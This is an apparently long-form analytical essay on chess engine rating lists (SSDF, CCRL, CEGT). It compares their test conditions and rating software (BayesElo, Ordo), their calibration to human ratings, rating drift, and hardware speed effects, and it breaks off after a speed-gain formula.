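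Sonas drew the stronger conclusion that it was a mistake to expect a program with an SSDF rating above 2800 to dominate the best grandmasters. He noted that people rated 2550 or more were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier, and that over 80% of the people in SSDF's calibration were rated below 2550. In *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, 2003), he even doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the best grandmasters.

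For 2003 he was right, since Kasparov drew both of his matches against computers that year. Computers won the matches Regan lists for the next three years. Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. Under the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of 417 and 120 points. Each match had only six games, so neither lead is precise, and Hydra ran on special hardware. But Hydra's win gives some reason to doubt that SSDF's top ratings were still far too high for play against people.

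The strength of the human opponents also affected the result. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, reported early evidence that top computers scored less than expected when they were favoured by more than 100 points, and more than expected against people rated above 2600. Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in both sections of a tournament in Argentina. Its opponents averaged 2445 in the stronger section and 120 points less in the weaker one, so its performance ratings were about 2740 and 2620. The margin of error for ten games at such a score is well over 100 points, so Shredder's results alone are weak evidence. The program Brutus scored 9 out of 11 against a field averaging just under 2500, a performance of about 2765. If the pattern was real, SSDF's use of mostly weaker players in 2000 would have made the programs look worse than they were against grandmasters.

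The type of event mattered too. Sonas found that computers did increasingly well as a match against one person went on, probably because the person tired, but he found no such trend in tournaments. Calibrating from matches would therefore tend to give computers higher ratings than SSDF's calibration, which used tournament games. The human ratings also came from games against people. In *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003), a reply to Sonas, Brutus programmer Donninger asked whether those ratings held against machines.

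SSDF had one other check, the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where people played against computers. In 1995 SSDF described its ratings as "fairly consistent" with the results, but gave no scores or number of games. The same sentence still appeared in the edition Laight quoted eight months before the 100-point cut, so it is weak evidence that the ratings were at the right level. Laight estimated that another event like it would cost about $120,000 and doubted that anyone would pay.

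Evidence about weak programs is even poorer, and some of it contradicts Tomic. In a forum thread, *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999*, a player estimated that CCRL ratings between 2500 and 2700 matched human ratings, but that an engine rated 1900 by CCRL played no better than 1500 against him. But he often won by repeating an earlier game, since the engine always gave the same replies, and his estimate concerns CCRL, whose low ratings are well above those of other lists.

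### What a rating of 3500 means

The last contest between a computer and people in Regan's table of major events took place in 2009. Later engines are tied to the human scale only through chains of games linking them to older programs. Karlsson wrote in 2000 that the relation between SSDF ratings and human ratings would most likely never be established, because nobody would play enough games.

Writers still compare SSDF ratings with human ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses SSDF's top rating of 3558 in July 2020 to measure how far machines had surpassed humans. An engine with that rating is clearly stronger than any human, but the size of the measured lead depends on how widely the list's ratings are spread.

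Magnus Carlsen's highest FIDE rating was 2882. If an engine's rating of 3500 is taken literally, it leads him by 618 points, and he could expect about one point in 36 games. Suppose instead that 2542 was the right level for the programs of 2000 and that every gap above it should shrink by the factor from Sonas's figures, so that 400 points become 250. The engine would then be rated about 3140 on the human scale, and Carlsen could expect 18%, or more than six points in 36 games. That factor comes from a few years of thin data and may shrink the gaps far too much for later engines. But there are no results against humans that could show which prediction is closer, so the rating of 3500 is best read as a prediction about games against other engines.

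### Ratings from the quality of moves

Regan's method places engines on the human scale without any games between engines and people. He had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate essentially every legal move in each position. He then used thousands of games by people rated between 1600 and 2700 to fit a model of how often players at each level choose inferior moves. For a new player, the model finds the rating that best matches the player's moves, which Regan calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. This rating does not depend on who won, and it excludes the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

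A game has dozens of moves but only one result, so the method can get more information from a short match than the results alone provide, but its margins of error are still wide. For example, Regan obtained a rating of 2120 ± 490 for the program Chess 4.7 from 159 moves in its 1978 match against the international master David Levy.

Junior's rating at Dortmund 2000 can also be calculated the ordinary way, from its results. It scored 4½ out of 9 against opponents whose ratings in Koroljow's data average 2702, so its performance rating was also 2702. The estimate from its moves was 2845 ± 165, a range that starts at 2680, so the two estimates are compatible. With such a wide margin, though, they could hardly have disagreed unless one was badly wrong.

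The method's scale does not extend far enough to rate modern engines. It rated Hydra's moves against Adams in 2005 at 3160 ± 115, but rated Jonny, the winner of the 2015 world computer championship, at 2970 ± 110 and the next four programs together at 3035 ± 50. Between 2005 and 2016, the leading rating on SSDF's list rose by more than 500 points. Regan warns that his numbers measure similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stop distinguishing players somewhere below 3100. An engine that finds a better move than Rybka 3 loses credit for it. The numbers also measure accuracy more than the ability to set an opponent difficult problems.

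Regan was preparing a version that used the stronger engines Komodo and Stockfish to evaluate moves. Stronger engines can identify better moves, but there are no human games from which to measure the error rate of a player rated 3500. With training games only from players rated up to 2700, the model would have to extrapolate 800 points to reach that level.

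## Why do CCRL, CEGT and other lists give one engine different ratings?

In February 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 on one CCRL list and 3612 on a CEGT list. The difference of 491 points is more than the top rating on the SSDF list gained between 2007 and 2017. Almost all of this difference arises because the two groups test under different conditions, calculate ratings with different software and set the level of their lists independently.

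### The volunteer lists

According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *CEGT*, Heinz van Kempen founded CEGT, which grew out of an earlier testing group called AEGT. CCRL and CEGT each run several lists at different speeds. The table also includes SCCT, a much smaller list.

| List | Time for each side | Pondering | Processors per engine | Games | Rating program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL 40/15 | 40 moves in 15 min, or 15 min + 10 s a move | off | 1 or 4 | 1.39 million (May 2022) | BayesElo |
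| CCRL Blitz | 2 min + 1 s a move | off | 1 to 8 | 1.96 million (May 2026) | BayesElo |
| CCRL Chess960 | 40 moves in 2 min | off | 1 | 0.81 million (February 2026) | BayesElo |
| CEGT 40/20 | 10 min + 5 s a move | off | 1 to 8 | 2.11 million (March 2026) | Ordo |
| CEGT 5+3 | 5 min + 3 s a move | on | – | 0.60 million (July 2025) | Ordo |
| SCCT | 3 min + 1 s a move | on | 2 cores per game | – | Ordo |

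CEGT's 40/20 list is named for a time control of 40 moves in 20 minutes, but its testers now use 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move.

The lists depend on a few volunteers. Hair (2013), in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*, credited 18 testers with the first million games on CCRL's fast list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, thanked six active testers for all of CCRL's lists together. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported that two of CEGT's lists had stopped because nobody was available to administer them. The 40/4 list was last updated in June 2025, with 4.19 million games, about twice as many as the 40/20 list, and the 5+3 list stopped a month later. CEGT had also stopped three other lists, so by March 2026 it was updating only the 40/20 list.

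Individual testers have produced several smaller lists. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Ingo Bauer's IPON ran from 2009 to 2019 and was the first pure engine list with pondering on. The wiki also names Andreas Strangmüller's FGRL, which dates from 2013, and Stefan Pohl's SPCC. Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, publishes a list of very short games. These lists cover fewer engines, but one tester can keep the conditions uniform. Kirill Kryukov, a member of CCRL, said that using one opening book was easy when testing alone but caused problems in a large team, where everyone had a favourite.

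### Equal thinking time on unequal computers

CCRL's testers own different computers, so each tester adjusts the clock to the speed of the machine. CCRL chose a reference computer, and testers run a benchmark on their own machines to see how they compare. The first benchmark was a fixed calculation by the program Crafty, which took 48 seconds on the reference computer, an AMD Athlon. For the slow list, which allowed 40 moves in 40 minutes on that computer, the rule was:

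minutes for 40 moves = 40 × (benchmark time in seconds) / 48

In CCRL's own example, a machine takes 55 seconds to run the benchmark, so its engines get 46 minutes for 40 moves. One tester's overclocked Core 2 Duo took 28 seconds, which gives 23 minutes. Engines on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 that took 68 seconds would need 57 minutes.

The benchmark uses only one processor, even on a machine with several, so engines restricted to one processor search about the same number of positions on every tester's machine. An engine that can use four keeps the advantage of the extra processors, which raises its rating, so CCRL lists the one-processor and four-processor versions of an engine separately.

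CCRL had replaced both its reference computer and its benchmark by January 2020, when *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (11th January 2020)* (2020) listed an Intel i7-4770K at 3.5 GHz and Stockfish 10. The 40/40 list had become 40/15, and the 40/4 list had become 40/2. The Intel processor does more in a minute, so the shorter times did not reduce computation in proportion. But the two changes can't both have kept the amount of computation the same. If 15 minutes on the new machine equal 40 on the old one, then 2 minutes equal about 5⅓, a third more than the 4 minutes the fast list used to allow.

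Any benchmark of this kind measures how fast a computer runs one particular program. Stockfish 10 was released before engines evaluated positions with small neural networks, so a processor that is especially good at neural network arithmetic would speed up today's engines more than it would speed up Stockfish 10. Today's engines would then get somewhat more computation on that machine than CCRL intended.

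### Openings and levels

SSDF let programs use their own tournament opening books. CCRL disables these books, excludes engines whose book can't be disabled, and has both sides use a general book. It also bars engines from learning from earlier games. A tuned book therefore can't raise a CCRL rating as it could an SSDF rating, but the CCRL rating also leaves out any real skill the programmer put into the book. CCRL engines may use endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. SCCT allows smaller tables and picks its openings at random from a fixed collection.

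Even a neutral book has some effect. A forum member in the thread *CCRL 40/15, 2m1s and FRC 40/2 lists updated (02-03-2024)* (2024) guessed that switching from one balanced book to another could change an engine's performance by as much as 10 points, though he said he had no hard evidence. Among top engines, 10 points can be a difference of several places on the list.

The overall rating level is chosen separately for each list. SCCT fixes the engine Shredder 13 at 3250 on its list of 3-minute games, but SCCT (2021) fixes it at 3275 on a list of 10-minute games. CCRL's Blitz list has it at 3283. Comparing one engine's rating on the first SCCT list with a rival's on the second would therefore introduce a 25-point error from the choice of level alone.

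### Three ways to calculate a rating

EloStat, an older rating program, relies on the average rating of an engine's opponents, the same shortcut as SSDF's program. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives an example in which this fails. In three games among four players, A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. The only evidence about B and C is their draw, yet EloStat puts them 218 points apart.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote BayesElo, found the same error in real tournaments. The engine NullMover had played in a higher division than the engine Natwarlal. In a promotion tournament, Natwarlal scored 23½ out of 32 and NullMover scored 12½, but EloStat rated NullMover 320 points higher. BayesElo rated Natwarlal 121 points higher.

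Ordo, by Miguel Ballicora, avoids the averages by searching for ratings at which each engine's expected points, added up over its actual opponents, match the points it scored. A draw is worth half a point, as in the ordinary Elo formula. The forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* has an example with nine games in a chain. A scores 2½ out of 3 against B, B draws once with C, and C scores 4½ out of 5 against D. Ordo rates B and C equal, with A 282 points above them and D 385 points below. These gaps are almost exactly what the Elo formula gives for each match.

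The thread also shows Ordo's ratings for the same games with extra options, including one that estimates White's advantage. With these options, C comes first, and D, with half a point from five games, is rated above A. An advantage of about 275 points for White would explain all the changes, if A and C had White in their matches and B had White in the draw. Nine games are far too few to separate the players' strength from the advantage of moving first.

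BayesElo works from a model of wins, draws and losses instead of the score alone. If W and B are the ratings of White and Black, a is White's advantage and d is the draw parameter, then:

probability that White wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − W − a + d)/400))

probability that Black wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − B + a + d)/400))

The remaining probability is that of a draw. By default, a is 32.8 and d is 97.3, values Coulom obtained from 29,610 games in the WBEC engine tournaments. Ignoring White's advantage, a draw parameter of 97.3 means that two equal engines draw 27% of their games. BayesElo then finds the ratings that make the actual results most likely, starting from a prior assumption that the players are fairly close in strength.

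EloStat puts the winner 600 points ahead after a single win, and gives the same gap after ten wins out of ten. BayesElo gives a gap of 82 points after one win and 338 after ten, because it uses a prior that has roughly the same effect as adding two drawn games to the match.

In the forum thread *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo*, Ballicora objected that 3 points out of 4 and 300 out of 400 should give the same rating with different margins of error. The programmer H. G. Muller replied that 3 out of 4 is often luck. If every winning probability is equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate after three wins and a loss is ⅔ rather than ¾, which lowers the engine's lead from 191 rating points to 120. After 300 wins and 100 losses, the same calculation gives a lead of 190. This initial assumption therefore hardly affects an engine with hundreds of games on a large list.

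The treatment of draws matters much more. In BayesElo's model, the probability of a draw is proportional to the probability of a win multiplied by that of a loss, so one draw affects the ratings as much as a win and a loss together. In Ordo, two draws equal a win and a loss. BayesElo compensates by stretching the ratings when its draw parameter, d, is high, and by default it then multiplies them by a factor that makes small rating gaps agree with the Elo formula. The correction works only if d matches how often the engines actually draw.

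The table applies these methods to three matches. The first two come from a forum thread, *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012). The third, between development versions of Stockfish and Reckless, comes from Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* (2026). The calculations leave out the prior and White's advantage.

| | Chiron v Deep Sjeng | Critter v Stockfish | Stockfish v Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
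| Wins, draws, losses | 50, 29, 21 | 44, 43, 13 | 670, 2,074, 256 |
| Score | 64.5% | 65.5% | 56.9% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 104 | 111 | 48 |
| BayesElo, d = 97.3 | 100 | 96 | 36 |
| BayesElo, d fitted to the match | 103 | 110 | 47 |
| Elo formula without the draws | 151 | 212 | 167 |

Critter scored more than Chiron, but BayesElo with its default draw parameter gives Critter the smaller lead. In the 2012 thread, Uri Blass used CCRL's figures to work out leads of 96 points for Critter and 103 for Chiron, and asked how a better result could mean a smaller difference. Adam Hair of CCRL answered that BayesElo gives a smaller gap when there are more draws. Fitting the draw parameter d to each match removes the anomaly.

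The last row shows how much ratings depend on the treatment of draws. Schröder has also published a list that ignores draws, and there Stockfish's lead over Reckless grows from 48 points to 167, although the games are the same. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Kaufman calls such ratings "WILO", for wins and losses. They predict the winner of a decisive game, but not the score of a match.

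### The dispute over the draw parameter

Kaufman raised the problem with CCRL in April 2023. The default draw parameter of 97.3 came from games that he dated to about 2006, when engines were much weaker and drew less often. By 2023, 38% of CCRL's fast games were draws, and he estimated the rate between evenly matched engines at 40% or slightly more, which called for a parameter of about 150 to 160. He suspected that the old value was compressing the top ratings, which would explain why CCRL's list seemed to show no progress while CEGT's did.

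He also pointed out an odd consequence of using one fixed value. Under BayesElo's model, a player whose advantage is worth d rating points wins half the games. So a head start large enough to win half the games, such as letting White make two moves at the beginning, is worth 97 points whether beginners or the best engines are playing. In ordinary Elo ratings, the value of such a head start rises steeply with the players' strength.

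CCRL's testers did not defend the number. They had tried other values more than ten years earlier, including 117.9 for fast games, but nobody remembered how they had arrived at it. One tester said they would gladly use better values but did not know how to calculate them and could not follow the paper describing the method. Kaufman suggested a shortcut, calculating d from the percentage of draws between engines rated within about 25 points of each other.

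BayesElo could already estimate White's advantage and the draw parameter from the games it was rating, using the command "mm 1 1". Hair had used this command on CCRL's games in 2012, when the group also recalculated its lists with new parameters. On the Chess960 list, the recalculation widened the gap between Chiron and Deep Sjeng from 112 to 119 points, and the gap between Critter and Stockfish from 107 to 114. At some point CCRL went back to the default parameters.

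CCRL adopted "mm 1 1" for all its lists in January 2024. The heading of its announcement gives the year as 2023, but that is almost certainly a mistake, since the testers were still using the defaults in April 2023. CCRL reported that the ratings had spread out from top to bottom, to a range similar to Ordo's.

A comparison from before the change gives an idea of how large the shift may have been. Schröder's figures in rebel13.nl's *Rating Lists* include the ratings of several one-processor engines on both groups' slower lists:

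| Engine | CCRL | CEGT | CCRL minus CEGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 (2008) | 3051 | 2920 | +131 |
| Houdini 3 (2012) | 3162 | 3071 | +91 |
| Komodo 8 (2014) | 3207 | 3147 | +60 |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | 3301 | 3313 | −12 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | 3506 | 3585 | −79 |

Stockfish 14 was rated 455 points above Rybka 3 on CCRL's list and 665 points above it on CEGT's. If CCRL's spread came to match Ordo's, CCRL's new calculation must have widened the gap between these engines on its list by roughly 200 points, though the lists' different test conditions may explain some of the disagreement. In that case, anyone who compares a CCRL rating from 2022 with one from 2025 may mistake the effect of the new calculation for progress.

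The new parameter solves only part of the problem, because BayesElo fits one value to the whole list and stronger engines draw more. On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, Ruffian 2.1.0, rated 2625, had drawn 26% of its games, and Reckless 0.9.0, rated 3766, had drawn 90%. If each engine's opponents were its equals, the right draw parameter would be about 92 for Ruffian and about 510 for Reckless. A single value is therefore bound to be too low for the strongest engines and too high for the weaker ones. Stronger chess players also draw more, so *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) proposes a rating system in which the chance of a draw can depend on the players' strength.

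Rating gaps on CCRL's lists still do not convert exactly into expected scores by the usual Elo formula. Stockfish 18 scored 63.4% on the list for Chess324, a variant with rearranged pieces. By the formula, that score implies a lead of 95 points over its average opponent, but its listed lead is only 72. Near the bottom of the Blitz list, NoC 4.20 scored 56.5%, which implies a lead of 45 points, but its listed lead is 56. Averaging the opponents' ratings may explain part of NoC's difference. It can't explain Stockfish's, because averaging makes the calculated lead too small for a strong engine with varied opponents.

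It is less clear that Ordo's ratings are better. Muller argued that games between engines support BayesElo's treatment of draws, and that rating programs without it predict results that are too extreme between the top and bottom of a list. Kai Laskos, another participant in the thread, thought the same data showed that BayesElo's ratings were too close together. Coulom remarked that nobody had used the data to compare how well the methods predict new results, a test that would settle the matter. Kaufman conceded that BayesElo might be the better system, but complained that its ratings, with a fixed draw parameter, could not predict how engines would rate on the human scale.

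### Stockfish 18 on three lists

CCRL's rating of 4103 comes from Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, Banks gives it a margin of 12 points either way after 2,649 games. CEGT's 3612 comes from ordinary chess with several times as much thinking time, and has a margin of 11 points after 2,800 games. Because both margins are so small, luck in the games explains almost none of the 491-point difference.

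Most of the difference between an engine's ratings must come from the overall level of each list. In September 2026, for example, CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Chess960 and 3829 in Chess324, and Dragon 3.3 at 3998 and 3734. Both engines were 264 points lower on the Chess324 list, and Stockfish led by 95 points on each.

The gaps between engines on CCRL's and CEGT's lists agree less closely. The next table shows how far four engines were behind Stockfish 18 in CEGT's ratings from February and March 2026 (the March ratings are from Schüle's update of 8 March) and in CCRL's Chess324 ratings from September.

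| Engine | Behind on CEGT 40/20 | Behind on CCRL Chess324 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 0 | 7 |
| Obsidian 16 | 17 | 63 |
| Alexandria 9.0 | 24 | 63 |
| Quanticade 3.0 | 42 | 109 |

The engines are in the same order, apart from a tie, but the larger gaps are about three times as wide on CCRL's list. The rating program is an unlikely cause, since BayesElo narrows the gaps between top engines. The difference more likely comes from the games. Shuffled positions give the stronger engine more chances to win, while ordinary openings with more thinking time lead to more draws, which limit how far apart two ratings can be.

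A difference between two engines is meaningful when both ratings come from the same edition of one list, with the same number of processors, and the gap is clearly larger than the margins of error. Stockfish 18's 42-point lead over Quanticade on CEGT's list meets these conditions. Stockfish 18 and Reckless 0.9.0 are tied on that list, so it doesn't show which is stronger. CCRL's lists don't show this either. In September 2026, Reckless led by 8 points in Chess960, about the size of each engine's margin of error, and Stockfish led by 7 in Chess324.

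If several lists agree on the order of two engines, that is better evidence than one list alone, because each has its own openings, time control and testers. The size of the gap applies only to the conditions of the list it comes from. Ratings from different lists also cannot be used to measure progress between versions. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, was rated 3792 on CCRL's Blitz list, while Stockfish 18 was rated 3612 and 4103 on other lists. Comparing 3792 with 3612 would suggest a loss of 180 points, and comparing it with 4103 would suggest a gain of 311.

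## Did a program's rating change after the program stopped changing?

Drift is a change in the rating of an unchanged program on unchanged hardware. It complicates any history that takes each year's leader from that year's list, because the lists may not share one scale. The table shows some cases from the Swedish list:

| Program | Earlier rating | Later rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mephisto Polgar | 2057 (94 games, 1989) | 1973 (1,693 games, 1995) | −84 |
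| Fritz 7 | 2748 (February 2002) | 2742 (574 games, July 2003) | −6 |
| Chess Tiger 15 | 2731 (517 games) | 2720 (784 games, July 2003) | −11 |
| Shredder 7.04 | 2810 (465 games, July 2003) | 2796 (1,269 games, July 2020) | −14 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 (end of 2008) | 3227 (end of 2010) | −11 |
| Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 (297 games, May 2023) | 3586 (600 games, December 2023) | −24 |

The early ratings of Fritz 7, Chess Tiger 15 and Shredder 7.04 come from SSDF reports in ChessBase's *Fritz back on the top* (2002), *Fritz tops the computer ratings* and *The first chess program to break 2800!* (2003). The early ratings of Deep Rybka 3 come from an online table of year-end leaders, which also gives 3232 for 2009.

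### Lucky starts

Lc0 0.29.0 was one of six new entries in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, and it entered in first place. By December its rating had fallen 24 points, from 3610 to 3586, while the other five had moved by between −1 and +9. The scale had therefore hardly changed, and the fall came from Lc0's own results. It must have played at about 3562 in its 303 later games, 48 points below its first rating. Luck can produce a difference that large between two samples of that size. Sandin wrote that Lc0 had not kept up its "strong start".

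A new leader is especially likely to have had a lucky start, because luck helped it become the leader. CCRL put the margin of error after 200 games at about 40 points. If ten equally strong programs each play 200 games, the highest of their ratings will be about 31 points too high on average, and that program will tend to lose those points as it plays more games. Newcomers' ratings don't tend to fall on average, because unlucky programs gain about as much as lucky ones lose.

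When readers asked why new computers started high and then fell, SSDF replied that they didn't. In early 1994, it had checked the 28 programs that had joined the list since autumn 1991 and found that exactly half had gained points and half had lost them. The King, running on a ChessMachine card, had fallen by 72 points, while Zarkov 2.5 had risen by 65 and Chessmaster 3000 by 51. SSDF admitted that most of the programs that lost points had high ratings, but regarded this as "pure chance". Selection produces this pattern, because programs with high early ratings are more likely to have had lucky results. Readers were therefore probably right that programs at the top of the list tended to fall, although newcomers in general did not.

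Some leaders did keep their ratings. Laight gave Chess Tiger, the leader in December 1999, a rating of 2696, which became 2596 after the 100-point cut of August 2000. This was apparently version 12, which Sandin and Haworth list at 2600 in July 2020.

Ratings based on thousands of games change less. CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Chess960 in February 2026 and at 4093 in September. The 10-point drop is smaller than the 12-point margin of error on the earlier rating.

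SSDF also attributed the Polgar's 84-point fall to chance, but a change to the whole list may explain most of it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered all its ratings by about 70 points in 1989, the year the Polgar was first rated. If that first rating came before the change, the program fell only about 14 points relative to the rest of the list, well within the first rating's margin of 57.

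### New opponents

A program's rating can also fall because later opponents exploit a weakness that earlier ones did not. ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002) includes a possible case. In September 1999, when SSDF had just started using a 450 MHz K6-2 processor, Nimzo 99 was about 35 points ahead of Hiarcs 7.32. In July 2020, it was 52 points behind on the same processor. Newer opponents may have suited Hiarcs better, but both programs' first ratings on the K6-2 were probably based on few games. Hiarcs was also 21 points ahead on SSDF's older 200 MHz Pentium in the 2020 list, so Nimzo may just have started well on the K6-2.

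By July 2020, Deep Rybka 3 had fallen to 3194, 44 points below its 2008 rating. Its successor, Deep Rybka 4, had fallen from 3221 at the end of 2012 to 3198. If newer engines were especially good at beating Deep Rybka 4, it should have scored less against them than its 2020 rating predicts. It scored 85½ points in 282 games against seven newer programs, including four versions of Komodo, while the Elo formula predicts about 91. The shortfall of about 5½ points is in the expected direction, but luck could easily explain it.

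### Changes without new games

Because SSDF recalculated the whole list for each edition, a program's rating could change even if it played no new games. The Baron 3.43 had played 680 games on SSDF's Ryzen processor by July 2020 and had played no more on it by December 2023. Its score stayed at 26%, but its opponents' average rating fell from 3272 to 3259, and The Baron's rating fell with it, from 3088 to 3076.

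The same effect can change the spread of a whole list. SSDF noticed that the list seemed to be "squeezed" as it added games, with the gap between top and bottom shrinking, and suspected a deficiency in Elo's system. The lists of April 1995 and July 2020 show the squeeze. Twelve computers have the same number of games in both, so new games of their own can't have changed their ratings. All twelve fell, mainly because of the 100-point cut, but the stronger ones generally fell further. Novag Ruby, rated 1878 in 1995, lost 94 points, and MChess Pro 3.12 on the slower 486 processor, rated 2234, lost 106.

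One reason for the squeeze may be that SSDF averaged the opponents' ratings. This can bring two programs' ratings closer together after a very one-sided match, even when the stronger program wins every game. For example, suppose that in 1995 the Mephisto Polgar had lost another match 20–0 to Genius 3.0 on a 486 PC, a program rated 395 points higher. The match would have raised the average rating of the Polgar's opponents by 3.9 points, but reduced its overall score from 42% to 41.5%, which would have lowered its rating by only 3.5 points. The Polgar would therefore have gained almost half a point overall. By the same arithmetic, Genius would have lost almost half a point.

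Luck also makes the ratings on a new list too spread out. The programs at the top tend to have been lucky and those at the bottom unlucky, so their ratings move towards the middle as they play more games.

### Did old machines lose points to faster ones?

In *Dedicated Chess Computer Ratings (History)*, Byrne (2005) argued on a computer chess forum that old machines' ratings would inevitably fall as faster opponents kept joining a small pool. Machines such as the TASC R30 and the Mephisto Genius 68030 ran on hardware from the early 1990s, and he estimated that the newest PCs were 500 to 1,000 times as fast, or more in some cases. He thought the old machines would still do about as well against people as before.

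Byrne was replying to a post that compared SSDF's ratings with an American magazine's ratings from mid-1994, which were based on games against people. The two lists had different scales from the start, which makes the R30 appear to have lost many points between the magazine's 2498 and SSDF's 2274 in 2005. The Mephisto Vancouver 68030 was already 219 points lower on SSDF's list in April 1995 (2234) than in the magazine in 1994 (2453). By July 2020 SSDF rated it at 2130, and the 100-point cut explains nearly all of that further fall.

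SSDF's later lists also contradict Byrne's prediction. Between July 2003 and July 2020, the top rating rose from 2810 to 3558. In that time, the Mephisto Atlanta played 80 more games and gained one point, the Genius 68030 played 20 more and gained one, and the Novag Sapphire II played 40 more and lost one. The R30 also lost a point, although it had played no new games. But these machines rarely played the fastest PCs. The Atlanta's opponents had an average rating of only 1970 in 2020.

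Byrne's argument about the games themselves was stronger. In the match results that Pribut reprints with the April 1995 list, the Polgar scored 29 points in 336 games against 17 computers rated more than 225 points above it, while the Elo formula predicts about 52. The Mephisto MM 5 scored 14½ points in 144 games against eight such opponents, compared with a prediction of about 25. Both shortfalls are too large to be explained by luck alone. SSDF's averaging kept these defeats from pulling down the old machines' ratings. The true gaps in results between computers were therefore wider than the list showed.

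### Published histories on a later scale

Genius 3.0 led the list in April 1995 with a rating of 2439, but its rating in the July 2020 list is 2313, 126 points lower. The online table of year-end leaders gives MChess Pro 5.0, the leader at the end of 1995, a rating of only 2306. That is 133 points below Genius 3.0's April rating, but the top rating had not really fallen that far in eight months.

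The ratings of individual computers show when the scale changed. The earliest list in this comparison is one that Alliot (1990) posted to a newsgroup.

| Computer | November 1990 | April 1995 | July 2003 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Elite 68030, version 9 | 2120 | 2122 | – | 2024 |
| Mephisto Portorose 68020 | 2116 | – | – | 2032 |
| Mephisto Polgar, 5 MHz | – | 1973 | – | 1875 |
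| TASC R30, version 2.5 | – | – | 2275 | 2274 |
| Mephisto Atlanta | – | – | 2087 | 2088 |

The ratings hardly changed between 1990 and 1995 or between 2003 and 2020. They fell by about 100 points between 1995 and 2003, which is consistent with the cut of August 2000.

The online table puts its early leaders on the lowered scale. For 1990 it gives the Mephisto Portorose 68030 2138, although Alliot's list from November of that year has 2248. All 22 of the table's ratings from 1984 to 2006 are between 0 and 7 points below those in the July 2020 list. Ratings copied from a new list each year would differ from the 2020 ratings by much more. The table also gives the Mephisto Amsterdam 1827 for both 1985 and 1986, even though SSDF lowered its list in 1986. Whoever compiled the table probably took all these ratings from one list, published around the end of 2006.

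From 2007 on, the table seems to use ratings from each year's own list, since Deep Rybka 3 has a different rating in each of its three years as leader. This hides some of the later progress. In the table, the top rating rises by only three points between 2008 and 2013, from 3238 for Deep Rybka 3 to 3241 for Komodo 5.1. The July 2020 list rates the same two programs 51 points apart, at 3194 and 3245.

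Combining lists published before and after the cut causes a larger error. Genius 3.0 was rated 2439 in April 1995, only 25 points below the July 2020 rating of Fritz 5, the leader at the end of 1998. When both ratings come from the 2020 list, Fritz 5 is 151 points above Genius 3.0.

### Joining two editions

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to take all the ratings from one late edition that includes every program of interest. When no such edition exists, programs that appear in both lists can connect them:

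1. Find the programs that appear in both editions with the same version and hardware. Names can vary. For example, SSDF listed the Mephisto London 68030 at 36 MHz in 2003 and 33 MHz in 2020.
2. Subtract each program's old rating from its new one and take the median difference. A few programs with very lucky starts affect the median less than the average. MChess Pro 4.0 on a Pentium, for instance, fell by 161 points between April 1995 and July 2020 after an early rating based on 150 games.
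3. Compare the median differences near the top and bottom of the list. If they agree, add the overall median to every old rating.

The table applies this procedure to three pairs of SSDF lists, using the short list for 1995, 2003 and 2023.

| Editions | Programs in both | Median change | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1995 to July 2020 | 55 | −101 | −116 (top 11) | −94 (bottom 10) |
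| July 2003 to July 2020 | 50 | +1 | −4 (top 10) | +2 (bottom 10) |
| July 2020 to December 2023 | 17 | −2 | −12 (top 5) | −2 (bottom 5) |

The 2003 and 2020 lists match almost without adjustment. No single constant converts the 1995 list to the 2020 one, because the programs at the top fell 22 points further than those at the bottom. Only recalculation can change the rating of a program with no new games. Judging by the twelve such computers, recalculation explains a fall of about 110 points at the top of the 1995 list. Lucky early results probably explain most of the few remaining points of the leading programs' fall.

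If ratings at the top and bottom of a list changed by different amounts, the correction has to vary with the rating, for example along a straight line fitted to the programs in both lists. CCRL's ratings need this kind of correction because a change of calculation method in January 2024 spread them out. For SSDF's last two pairs of editions, most old ratings need almost no correction, except those of the strongest engines of July 2020. Stockfish 11, for example, had lost 29 points by December 2023.

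## How much of the rise came from faster hardware?

Each SSDF rating is for a program on a particular computer, so it reflects both software and hardware. Fritz 6 on a 450 MHz processor was rated 150 points above Fritz 5 on a 200 MHz one, but those two ratings alone don't show how much of the gain came from the new version. To measure the effect of the hardware, testers run the same program on both computers and compare its ratings. The gap between two programs on the same computer measures the difference in software.

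### Points per doubling of speed

In 1995, SSDF said that doubling a processor's clock speed gained a program about 70 points. It had found this ten years earlier by running chess computers such as the Constellation and the Plymate at different speeds, and it thought the rule still held for much stronger PC programs. Some people believed certain programs gained more than others, but SSDF replied that nobody had proved this and that the differences in its own results could be due to chance.

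The rule extends to other increases in speed with a formula that Ricardo Gibert gave in a forum discussion, quoted by Byrne (2003), in *How many ELO-points can i expect for getting an Engine 20% faster*:

gain = points per doubling × log(speed ratio) / log(2)

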